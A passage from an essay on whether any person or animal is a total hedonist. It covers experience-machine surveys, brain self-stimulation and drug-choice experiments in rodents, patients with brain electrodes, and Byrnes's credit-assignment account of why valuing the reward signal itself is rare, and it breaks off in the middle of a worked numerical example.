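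De Brigard gave each of three versions of this story to 24 students, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results. Of the students told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent chose to return to it. Of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did. Of those told they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, 50 per cent did. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds aversion to risk.

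These results count against Nozick's explanation of why people refuse, but they give little support to total hedonism. Half the students in the Monaco version turned down what sounds like a more pleasant life to keep their own. A total hedonist who expected to enjoy Monaco more would have gone. Three students chose the prison, which is hard to explain as a search for pleasure.

Status quo bias helps the hedonist only if it distorts people's forecasts, so that an unfamiliar life seems less enjoyable than it would be or the loss of a familiar one seems more painful. If people want to keep their own lives even when another life would be more pleasant, the bias is itself a desire for something other than pleasure. People weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains, which would fit either account.

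The students may also have been thinking of particular people, since someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows, as the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011. In a version that emphasised how different life outside would be, 59 per cent of De Brigard's students chose to stay. When Smith gave a similar choice to a more varied group in two countries, and stressed that leaving would mean starting a new life, 71 per cent chose to stay.

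*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of conference slides, reports a direct test of how much relationships matter. Weijers asked 140 American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imagine being offered a place in a machine. The machine would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with "enhanced versions" of their favourite people, and 42 per cent said they should accept. He told a second group of 101 that their friends and family had all entered their own machines and would be out of reach either way, and 68 per cent of that group said they should accept.

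A total hedonist would have accepted the first offer, because the machine was already far more enjoyable than ordinary life. If the two groups were otherwise similar, about a quarter of respondents would refuse while their friends were still in the real world and accept once their friends had left it. Those people are not total hedonists, and they apparently stay out of the machine to be with the actual people they love rather than to stay in contact with reality as such.

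### Choosing for a stranger

De Brigard's reversal does not remove status quo bias, because in his version the bias favours the machine. Weijers tried to balance the bias with a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. When Weijers asked roughly 80 students what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, about 55 per cent chose the machine.

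That is about 40 percentage points more than the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. In his slides, Weijers attributes 16 points of the difference to removing distracting features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to balancing the status quo. By this estimate, status quo bias explains less than a third of the difference, although its share might have been different if he had made the changes in another order.

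Choosing for Boris also addresses another hedonist reply, that people refuse because they find the thought of plugging in unpleasant. Nozick told his readers to disregard that feeling, but a small discomfort now can deter people from a larger benefit later, as when they put off going to the dentist. Respondents who choose for Boris don't have to imagine electrodes in their own heads.

However, this design no longer measures what respondents want. A student who says the machine would be best for Boris has given an opinion about Boris's well-being. She might think the same about herself and still stay out, because she wants other things more than she wants her own life to go well. The mother of a small baby, for example, could believe that the machine would give her the best possible life and never consider entering it. Löhr found that some people who reject the machine for themselves would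 advise a stranger to enter it permanently. He reports that others have taken such findings as evidence of bias. But the respondents may also be consistent, since they have attachments of their own and know of none that the stranger has.

### Pills and pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven still asked people to choose for themselves, but made the choice less strange by replacing the machine with a pill. A person who takes the pill feels much better but still perceives the world correctly, so she can go home to her real family. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill.

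The pill involves no tank or electrodes, which removes much of the discomfort, but nearly half of the respondents still did not choose it. Some may have doubted that such a pill could be safe. Others may have wanted feelings that fit their circumstances, as a widow might not want to be cheerful at her husband's funeral. The 53 per cent who would take the pill need not be total hedonists, because it lets them keep most of the other things they care about.

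In a more ambitious defense of hedonism, the philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure determines how all our desires form, so that even the desire to stay in reality comes from pleasure. But his argument would establish only something like Garson's reinforcement hedonism, which allows people to want reality for its own sake.

In 2021 Inglis asked respondents at a Chinese university about a machine closer to wireheading, which gives every sentient being a constant heroin-like high without simulating a world. Only 5.3 per cent said that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. This suggests that much of the appeal of Nozick's machine comes from the novels and friendships it simulates. However, a person can object on moral grounds to connecting everyone while wanting such a machine for herself.

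### When both lives are equally pleasant

Each offer so far changes both pleasure and something else. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, revised the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Of 81 Mechanical Turk workers, 73 said he should choose reality. Judging by their explanations, seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

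A total hedonist would be indifferent between the two lives, but Rowland didn't offer a "no difference" box. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Rowland replies that indifferent respondents should have split about equally between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice didn't matter. This is a good reply, although indifferent respondents might have picked reality because it sounded more respectable.

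Another worry is that choosing reality in this version does not require giving up any pleasure. Someone who is nearly certain that only pleasure is good for Boris should still choose reality for him, in case she is wrong. A person whose dominant motive is reward would also choose reality for herself when the pleasures are equal, but would abandon it for slightly more pleasure. So even if Rowland's respondents would choose for themselves as they chose for Boris, the result counts against total hedonism but does not show that they would give up any pleasure for reality.

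Rowland also explains that Weijers's result does not support hedonism, because people may think that reality is good in itself but that enough pleasure is better. That would explain why 87 per cent of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison while only 50 per cent preferred it to Monaco. In Weijers's American survey, respondents who had felt depressed for more of the previous week were more likely to accept the machine. He warns that he tested many variables without correcting for their number, but we would expect this pattern if some people accept mainly to escape an unhappy life.

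### Imagined pleasure and real reward

Smith also objected that survey respondents cannot put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is an advantage, since people judge better when they are calm. That may be true of judgements about what is good for people, but Smith's objection is strong if the question is what people would do.

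None of the respondents has felt the machine's pleasures. Their answers are good evidence of what they want now, but not of what they would want after trying the machine, just as refusing an addictive drug is not good evidence of what someone would want after a few doses. De Brigard's reversed scenario has the same problem, because his students imagined that their own ordinary lives, with their ordinary pleasures, had taken place in a machine.

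Surveys could also overstate people's willingness to plug in. Someone who ticks "accept" for a hovertube passenger in 2062, as in Weijers's American survey, might refuse to enter a real experience machine.

Nozick's offer is also a single decision about the rest of a life, or at least about the next two years. He thought short periods on the machine might be quite acceptable. A person with a real source of reward within reach would have to decide repeatedly, sometimes when she was tired or unhappy. She might refuse the machine for life but accept an hour of it, then want another hour. Researchers have observed such repeated choices in animals and a few patients with electrodes in their brains.

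## Animals and patients who can trigger reward directly

Since the 1950s, researchers have let rats, mice and a few people trigger reward directly by pressing a lever or button. Some of the rats starved. They look more like total hedonists than anyone in the surveys does.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University. An electrode missed its target in one rat's brain, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild current. Olds at first thought the rat was curious. He and Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, 1954). The septal area lies near the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus.

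According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each test consisted of three hours with the lever connected and 30 minutes with it disconnected. The researchers counted the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. According to SimpleStudy, a website of student notes, rats with septal electrodes pressed in more than 75 per cent of intervals while the lever worked and in less than 22 per cent when it did not. Olds and Milner called this reward's control over the animals "extreme". But the box offered the rats nothing else to do, so they gave up very little by pressing.

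Olds soon tested a hungry rat. In the 1956 account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he kept the rat without food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there, stopped at that point every time, and never reached the food.

How hard a rat works for brain stimulation depends on where the electrode is. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports rates of about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain, 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus and up to 7,000 in part of the midbrain. Rats that had an hour a day at the lever kept up the same rate for months. The site mattered even more when Olds gave the rats a day or two at the lever. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the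 same rate. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times whether it had an hour or the whole day. The popular picture of a rat that cannot stop therefore fits the hypothalamic rats better than the septal rats that made Olds and Milner famous.

Olds also measured how much pain a rat would accept. After three stimulations at one end of a box, the rat had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at the other end. Well-fed rats crossed for stimulation at shock levels that stopped rats that had gone 24 hours without food from crossing to eat. Olds estimated that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. But every rat gave up once he raised the shock high enough.

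Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats one hour a day to press a lever for all their food, then added a second lever that stimulated the brain. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent the hour on the second lever and ate too little to survive, while rats with septal electrodes kept pressing for food.

The one-hour limit matters because rats with constant access to both food and rewarding stimulation kept eating and sleeping, as Valenstein and Beer had reported in 1964. A rat that can eat at any time only has to take a break when it gets hungry enough. To eat, Routtenberg and Lindy's rats had to leave the stimulation lever during the one hour when it worked, and their hunger would be worst later, when they could reach neither lever. They starved because they chose stimulation over food during that hour, which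 shows a strong preference but not that food had lost its value.

Olds's other observations suggest that the urge to press the lever depended partly on the last pulse. When he switched off the current, his first lever-pressing rat pressed it about seven more times and went to sleep. A single free pulse set it going again. But rats in a maze would run to the lever on the first trial of the day, before they had received any current. That first run took them over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had learned where the stimulation was and wanted it in advance.

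The rats may not have wanted reward in general. At some electrode sites, a hungry rat pressed the lever faster than a full one. At one site, a castrated male pressed only while testosterone injections kept his hormone level up. Where hunger increased pressing, testosterone tended to reduce it. Olds concluded that the brain has something like a food-reward system and a sex-reward system, and that electrodes reach one or the other. If so, a rat at the lever resembles an animal with an unusually strong appetite for something like food or sex, rather than one that has recognized the reward signal behind its appetites.

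### Drugs against sugar and company

Intravenous drugs act less directly than electrodes, but they let researchers offer animals more alternatives to the drug. The most alarming results come from experiments that offered the fewest alternatives. In 1985 Bozarth and Wise let rats inject themselves with cocaine or heroin around the clock for 30 days. Although food and water were always available, 90 per cent of the rats on cocaine and 36 per cent of those on heroin died.

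In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats an alternative to cocaine. Eight times a day, a rat could press one lever for a dose of cocaine or another for 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, but not both. Before choosing, it tried each lever twice to learn what each one did. Ninety-four per cent of the animals preferred saccharin. In the main group of 43 rats, the preference was already clear on the second day, although the rats still chose cocaine about 16 per cent of the time.

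The researchers tried hard to reverse this result:

- **Dose:** They raised the dose to six times the original, which was half the amount that causes convulsions.
- **Delay:** They held back the saccharin for up to 18 seconds, about three times as long as cocaine took to act.
- **Price:** They raised the number of presses for either reward from two to eight, which made the preference for saccharin stronger.
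- **History:** They gave 11 rats cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks. The rats' daily intake more than tripled, and after ten days of choosing, none of the 11 preferred cocaine.

A follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured the difference by making rats work up to 16 times as hard for saccharin as for cocaine and finding the point at which they chose the two equally often. Most rats valued cocaine less than sweet water. Fewer than 15 per cent of the heaviest past users kept taking cocaine even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar.

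Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge, however, that most monkeys in earlier experiments chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even while losing a lot of weight. In one study, every monkey preferred the highest dose to a sugar pellet. Primates may be more susceptible to cocaine, or a single pellet may be a poor substitute for a sweet drink. Preferences can also change within one animal. Opioid-dependent monkeys choose opioids over food more often during withdrawal, and morphine blocks this increase, according to *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, a 2012 review.

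A rat that chooses saccharin could still be a total hedonist, if such a rat is possible. Saccharin has no calories, so the rat gets a sweet taste but nothing its body needs. It is choosing one source of pleasure over another, and a total hedonist would do the same if saccharin were more pleasant. But the experiment counts against the idea that a chemical shortcut to reward must be preferred to every ordinary source of it.

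It also counts against the cruder idea that animals seek as much dopamine as they can get. Lenoir and colleagues pooled the results of 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region central to reward, far more than sweet drinks did. Yet the rats chose the sweet drink. The researchers suggest that receptors may become less sensitive when dopamine is very high, that sweetness may act more strongly on the brain's opioid systems, or that cocaine may be stressful as well as rewarding. They consider the last explanation unlikely in heavily exposed rats, which no longer hesitated before trying the cocaine lever.

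Company draws rats away from drugs at least as well as saccharin does. Marco Venniro and his colleagues let rats press one lever for a drug or another to open a door to a second rat. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that the rats chose the door more than 90 per cent of the time, even after taking methamphetamine for many days. Their paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), reports that the preference held for both sexes, for different drugs and doses, and for rats with high scores on a measure of addiction. The preference weakened when the researchers delayed the company or punished the rat for choosing it.

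The choice had lasting effects too. When researchers took the drug away from rats, the rats pressed for it more after 15 days than on the first day. Males, for example, went from about 15 presses in half an hour to about 35. The number barely changed in rats that had given up the drug for company.

These rats may have enjoyed the contact without caring about each other. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, a rat study from April 2026, researchers artificially activated the neurons that social contact had activated, and rats would work for this stimulation alone. Social contact evidently activates the same sort of reward system as electrodes do. To test whether a rat wants anything for its companion, an experimenter would have to offer it a way to help the companion without getting any contact.

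### Pressing on despite punishment

Electrodes activate many kinds of cell at once, and cocaine acts in many places, so experiments with them can't easily show whether dopamine alone could produce addiction. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues at the University of Geneva tested this with mice whose dopamine neurons fired in response to light. The mice could trigger the light by pressing a lever, and all of them learned to do so. When the researchers added a mild electric shock to the feet, some mice stopped pressing the lever and others continued.

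In these experiments, somewhat more than half the mice have persevered despite punishment. The share is smaller for cocaine. Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues (2004) gave rats about three months of access to it, and 17 per cent met all three of their criteria for addiction, one of which was continuing despite shocks. Pascoli and colleagues (2022) found that all their mice learned to take cocaine but only some kept taking it when punished.

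Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that the researchers could not yet explain why the genetically identical mice differed. But in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, Pascoli and colleagues (2018) located the difference in a connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate options, to the dorsal striatum, which helps to select actions. The connection was stronger in the mice that persevered. When the researchers strengthened it in mice that had stopped, those mice began pressing compulsively. Weakening it in the mice that had persevered had the opposite effect.

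*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, a May 2026 study with the same basic design, gives a reason to doubt that the persevering mice simply got more out of the light. Before any punishment, the researchers increased the effort required for each burst of light until the mouse gave up. Mice that would later resist the shocks gave up at about the same point as mice that would not. The two groups seem to have wanted the light about equally and to have differed in how the shock affected their behaviour.

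A total hedonist would stop when the pain outweighed the pleasure. A compulsive mouse may continue past that point, and if it does, it is further from total hedonism than a mouse that quits.

### Wanting without liking

The distinction between "wanting" and "liking" makes sense of this. It relies on a way of measuring pleasure that does not depend on what the animal works for. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Human babies make similar faces. Kent Berridge and his colleagues film these reactions and count them frame by frame.

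In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar water reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as ever. They had lost the urge to get food but apparently kept the pleasure of tasting it.

An electric current in the side of the hypothalamus, among the sites that Olds had made famous, can make a well-fed rat eat. A 1962 study, *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, found that every animal that ate in response to the current would also work hard to switch it on. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested the natural explanation, that the current made food taste better, by putting sugar on rats' tongues during stimulation. The current did not increase the rats' "liking" reactions. If anything,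 it made them react as though the sugar tasted slightly worse.

A hedonist can reply that these rats mistakenly expected pleasure, but Robinson and Berridge (2013) made this harder to believe. They taught rats that the appearance of one lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, which the rats hated, and the rats learned to keep away from that lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats severely salt-deficient, which they had never been before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over to it and nibbled it. They had never enjoyed the salty water, so no memory of enjoying it could have drawn them. A committed hedonist would have to say they had an inborn expectation that salt would now taste good.

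In 2020 Warlow and colleagues, also in Berridge's laboratory, put an electrified rod in a rat's cage and used light to stimulate part of the rat's amygdala whenever the rat came near the rod. Ordinary rats touched the rod once or twice and then avoided it. The stimulated rats kept going back to touch it despite repeated shocks. In related work from the same laboratory, rats would not press a lever for this stimulation alone, so the stimulation probably did not produce a pleasure that compensated for the pain.

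These rats come close to the case Garson was missing, a creature that strongly wants something it doesn't expect to enjoy. Nobody can ask the rats what they expected, and lip-licking is only an outward sign of pleasure. But the hedonist now has to suppose that a rat that has just been shocked several times expects to enjoy the next shock.

Lever-pressing can therefore mean several things. In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens* (Cole, Robinson and Berridge, 2018), mice intensely sought the excitation of one class of neurons by touching a metal spout or going to a particular place. This shows that the excitation attracted them, but not whether they enjoyed it. Pressing could also be a habit with no goal. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher and colleagues contrast dopamine self-stimulation studies, which point to an overactive goal-directed system, with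 drug studies in which habit takes over. They suggest that the disagreement may partly disappear if researchers separate seeking a drug from taking it.

Habit does not fully explain self-stimulation in mice. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice changed how fast they pressed when the number of presses needed for a burst of light changed. Unlike mice working for food, they never seemed to have had enough. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014), mice quickly cut down their pressing when the light stopped coming, whereas mice acting purely from habit should have kept pressing for longer.

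### Patients with electrodes

People can say what stimulation feels like, but very few have been able to stimulate themselves freely. The best-known is a 24-year-old man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath called patient B-19. He had epilepsy, severe depression and a history of drug use. He was also gay, and Heath and his colleague Charles Moan were trying to make him heterosexual. They put electrodes in his brain, including in the septal area, and gave him a box with buttons to trigger the stimulation. In 1972 they reported that he pressed the buttons about 1,500 times in one three-hour session, felt intense euphoria and sexual arousal, and protested when they took the box away.

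The work was indefensible. Heath and Moan treated B-19's sexuality as an illness. They put electrodes deep in his brain, partly to change his sexuality, and hired a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while they recorded his brain activity. A psychiatric patient in his position probably could not have refused freely. The case is also weaker as evidence because nearly everything known about B-19 comes from two men who wanted their treatment to succeed.

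B-19's session was supervised and lasted only three hours, so he had little chance to neglect anything. He does not seem to have resisted the urge to press the buttons. But the stimulation increased his interest in sex with other people, which suggests the buttons had not become all he wanted. Berridge (2003), in *Pleasures of the Brain*, doubts that B-19 felt much pleasure, since the published reports hardly ever quote him saying so. They mostly describe arousal and a desire to press again.

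An earlier case of Heath's supports this reading. The patient, who had narcolepsy, had three buttons and preferred the one that stimulated his septal area. He said that pressing it felt like building up to an orgasm, and that he pressed it so often because he was trying to reach one. He never did, which frustrated him. He also used the device to keep himself awake.

The case closest to the starving rats is a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain, described in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986). Her doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus to relieve the pain, and she controlled it with a dial. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations, though never an orgasm. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial and tampered with the device to get more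 current. She kept stimulating herself through episodes of dangerously fast heartbeat and, later, anxiety attacks.

She also begged her family at times to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. If her desire for stimulation had always been her strongest, she would never have asked them to limit it, so another desire was stronger at least some of the time. She may have wanted to look after her family again, or only to escape the anxiety, which would be a hedonist's reason. The report describes her behaviour in more detail than her feelings about the people she was neglecting.

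Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes run continuously to treat a disorder, has since produced milder cases. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a German man whose electrodes near the nucleus accumbens treated obsessive-compulsive disorder. While a doctor adjusted the voltage, one setting made him so happy that it frightened him, and he did not want to stay there. The next day he asked for slightly more than his therapeutic setting, to feel a little happier over the coming weeks. He wanted to feel good and to keep control of himself, which is hedonism-lite.

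Stimulating a reward region can make people want other things. In 2008 Schlaepfer and colleagues switched on electrodes in the same region in patients with depression that no treatment had helped. Within minutes one patient remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went to see it the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again. Neither asked for more current. However, these patients could not control the stimulation themselves. They might have been less interested in other activities if they had been able to raise the voltage and feel each increase.

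### Cocaine or money

Many more people have used drugs than electrodes. The psychologist Carl Hart recruited regular crack smokers who were not looking for treatment and had them live on a hospital ward. John Tierney described the procedure in the New York Times in 2013. Each morning a participant smoked a sample dose while blindfolded, so he could not see its size. Several times later in the day he could choose between another dose of the same size and five dollars, in cash or as a voucher, paid only when he left the hospital weeks later.

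Participants usually kept smoking when the dose was large, but often took the five dollars when it was small. In later sessions Hart raised the offer to 20 dollars, and every participant took the money.

These were small groups of volunteers in a safe place with regular meals, and their choices may not resemble those of someone alone with a supply of drugs. Contingency management tests the same idea in ordinary life. A clinic checks patients' urine several times a week and rewards them for clean samples. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 40 people dependent on cocaine received counselling, and half of them could also earn vouchers. The first clean sample earned $2.50, each further one in a row earned more, and a positive sample reset the value to $2.50. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Their longest unbroken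 period without cocaine averaged nearly 12 weeks, compared with six for the others.

A larger trial by Petry and colleagues (2005) showed more modest results. They offered half of 415 stimulant users the chance to draw for prizes when they gave clean samples. About 19 per cent of this group stayed abstinent for the full 12 weeks, compared with 5 per cent of those who received the usual treatment. Even so, when Bentzley and colleagues (2021) reviewed 157 studies of treatments for cocaine addiction, contingency management was the only type that clearly made patients more likely to test negative.

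A craving for cocaine isn't always stronger than every other desire, because vouchers get some people to abstain. But most people in Petry's trial failed to stay abstinent, so the craving is often stronger than a modest prize and all the usual reasons for quitting combined.

As with the rats and saccharin, a total hedonist could take the money, since she could spend it on something she would enjoy. We would learn more from knowing what patients want the money for. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a 2025 paper, proposes linking the payments to what each patient personally values. This approach would make little sense for people who valued nothing but the drug, though it is a hypothesis its authors have yet to test.

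### Is severe addiction total hedonism?

The psychiatric criteria for addiction describe behavior that can look like total hedonism. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, a 2021 review, lists two of them: continuing to use a drug when it causes problems in relationships, and giving up important social, occupational or recreational activities for it. A man who has lost his job and his marriage and spends each day getting heroin seems to care about only one thing.

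But he may still want the marriage he gives up. If he is ashamed of how he treated his wife, hides his drug use from his children or tries to quit for their sake, he values other things even though he keeps choosing the drug over them. A hedonist can reply that he only wants to be rid of the shame, but that is a general argument which addiction does not strengthen. A man who craves a drug he no longer enjoys is an awkward example for hedonists.

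A dominant reward motive is a more plausible description, at least of the worst periods. For an hour, Routtenberg and Lindy's rats chose stimulation over food they needed to survive. Portenoy's patient put it ahead of her family and her health for much longer. But the motive did not dominate when the alternative was 20 dollars, or when the patient asked her family to take the stimulator away. It also doesn't always last. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues analysed a large American survey in 2011 and found that about half the people who had ever been dependent on cocaine were no longer dependent within roughly five years.

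Severe addiction is therefore usually a very strong desire that rises and falls with cues, withdrawal and the available alternatives, in a person who still wants other things. It is not total hedonism, and it does not override every other motive. In a small number of animals and at least one patient, the desire dominated for long periods. No experiment has tested whether anything else still mattered to the rats at those times.

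These cases also differ from total hedonism because the desire is for something specific, not for whatever would raise a reward signal. Olds's rats ran to a particular place in a maze, and Hart's participants wanted crack. Byrnes remarks that people get hooked on cocaine by trying it, not by reading about it.

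## How learning from reward attaches value to many things

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident it would give him very intense feelings, and he has read papers on how it binds to dopamine transporters, but he feels more or less indifferent when he imagines taking it.

He attributes his indifference to credit assignment, the process that determines which thoughts, concepts or actions gain or lose value after a prediction error. He thinks this process responds strongly to an intense feeling experienced first-hand but only weakly to a description of one. He applies the same point to the reward signal itself to explain why total hedonism is rare.

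### Which thoughts get the credit

A child can't want her reward signal before she has a concept of it, just as she can't want marzipan before she has heard of it. Even then, she won't want it until credit assignment gives the concept value. Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, credit assignment follows a simple rule: when a reward is better or worse than predicted, whatever thought is active at the time gains or loses value. Nobody chooses which thought gets the credit, so a man who wins a prize may come to think more highly of hard work, or of the underwear he was wearing.

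Throughout childhood, surprising rewards arrive while a child is thinking about different things, so candy gains value on one occasion and her grandmother on another. Sometimes she is also thinking about feeling good, and that thought gains some value, which gives her hedonism-lite. Total hedonism would require everything else, including candy and her grandmother, to lose its value again, and Byrnes sees no likely way for that to happen.

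The child can plan a trip to the candy shop without thinking about reward at all. Wanting candy therefore differs from wanting reward, even if, as a psychological hedonist might object, the value attached to candy is by definition an estimate of future reward. Her estimate can also disagree with her beliefs, as Byrnes's does about cocaine, and it can outlast the reward. Byrnes imagines a depressed woman who has always liked jazz. She still wants to hear it because her value function has kept its old estimate, so she puts some on, finds that it does nothing for her, and turns it off.

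### Timing and built-in biases

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes lists three considerations that affect how much credit goes to the reward signal, one of which is timing. Credit probably goes mainly to thoughts that became active slightly before the prediction error, perhaps by half a second. The sight of candy on its way to the mouth fits this timing well, but the reward signal arrives together with the error.

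The brain seems to need to time credit assignment carefully. Byrnes imagines walking down a street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain assigned credit immediately, thinking about the programme would later make him expect pain in his back. He thinks the brain mostly attends to the punch before assigning credit, although the programme may still become slightly associated with pain.

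The timing of the reward signal makes it a poor candidate for credit, but it can still get credit because people anticipate rewards. A man who raises a glass of whisky while thinking how good he is about to feel has the concept of feeling good in mind just before the reward arrives.

Built-in biases also affect which concepts can get credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes an electric shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes nausea, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not sounds, so it can learn to associate nausea only with tastes. Taste aversion is also an exception to the half-second rule. An animal that feels sick comes to dislike what it tasted a few hours earlier, apparently because the neurons that represent a taste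 stay in a special state for hours after they fire, and nausea acts on whichever neurons are still in that state.

Byrnes suspects that there is also a bias towards concepts that depend simply on the senses and against abstract ones, although he says he is still confused about how it works. If he is right, this bias should protect people well against wanting their reward signal, which most have never heard of, but less well against wanting to feel good, since pleasure is vivid and familiar even to small children. An AI system might have a concept of its reward signal much earlier than a person does, and its designers would have to build in any such bias.

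### Finders keepers

The first concept to predict a reward accurately also tends to keep the credit for it, which Byrnes calls "finders keepers". Once the child's idea of candy predicts the reward, there is no prediction error left. After her biology lesson, her idea of the reward signal predicts the same reward just as well, but it gains no value because there is no error to learn from.

This is an application of blocking, an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats. The researcher first pairs one cue, such as a noise, with an outcome until the animal expects it, then presents the noise together with a new cue, such as a light, followed by the same outcome. When the researcher later tests the light alone, the animal typically does not respond to it, even though the outcome always followed the light in training. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning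 in an Insect* recounts that Kamin proposed that learning requires surprise, and that the Rescorla-Wagner model later expressed this idea as a formula. The formula uses what *The Dopamine Prediction Error* calls a summed-error term, which is the difference between the reward the animal gets and the total reward predicted by all the cues present.

People show blocking too. In an example from *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, participants first learn that apples lead to an allergic reaction. If they then see apples and a second food together before the same reaction, the model predicts that they will learn little about the second food. They should learn more about two new foods shown together, even if all the foods precede the reaction equally often. According to *Kamin Blocking Is Associated with Reduced Medial-Frontal Gyrus Activation*,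 blocking is reliably weaker in people with schizophrenia, which suggests that their brains use prediction errors abnormally.

Recordings of dopamine neurons fit the same account. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the neurons do not react when no reward follows a blocked cue, even after that cue has been paired with reward many times. When the cue appears alone and a reward follows, they respond as they would to an unexpected reward.

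An alternative explanation of blocking is that the animal pays no attention to the added cue. *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* tested this in crickets. Blocking occurred even when the crickets met the two cues together only once, which the researchers take as evidence for prediction error theory over the attentional theory. They also gave crickets a drug that, on their model, would stop them from learning to respond to a cue but not from learning to predict the reward. These crickets did not learn to respond to the cue when they were trained on it again. The cue had in effect blocked itself, because the crickets already expected the reward.

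Researchers dispute how reliably blocking occurs. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that their methods may explain the failures, for example because they relied on a single control procedure and paid too little attention to how noticeable and independent the cues were. The dispute mainly affects how strong a weak drive would be in Byrnes's argument. If blocking is only partial, the idea of the reward signal will gain some value each time it accompanies candy, but candy will keep some of its own.

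Blocking also fails when the reward is larger than predicted. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* describes an experiment in which rats' dopamine neurons were stimulated just as an expected reward arrived, to imitate the prediction error that a surprise would have caused. Someone who stimulates her own reward circuit creates this kind of error, and the idea of the reward signal can then gain a great deal of value.

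### Candy and direct stimulation in numbers

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, in a mind much simpler than any real one. The child has only two concepts, "candy" and "reward signal", and both start with a value of 0. With r for the reward, the Rescorla-Wagner rule is

δ = r − (the sum of the values of all active concepts),

and each active concept then changes by 0.5δ. If only one concept is active, this is the same rule as the one for the candies at the start, except that a candy is now worth 1.

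The child eats seven candies while thinking only of candy. Each one halves the remaining error, so the value of "candy" rises to 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 0.992. She then has her biology lesson and eats another candy with "reward signal" also in mind. The remaining error is about 0.008, and each concept gains half of it, so "reward signal" ends up with a value of about 0.004. The two values now add up to 1, so eating more candies with both concepts in mind would change neither value.

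Next, somebody lets her stimulate the circuit directly. Each stimulation gives a reward of 10, and only "reward signal" is active. After seven stimulations, the value of "reward signal" is about 9.92. "Candy" was not active, so its value has not changed.

| What happens | Active concepts | Reward each time | Value of "candy" afterwards | Value of "reward signal" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
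| Seven candies | candy | 1 | 0.992 | 0 |
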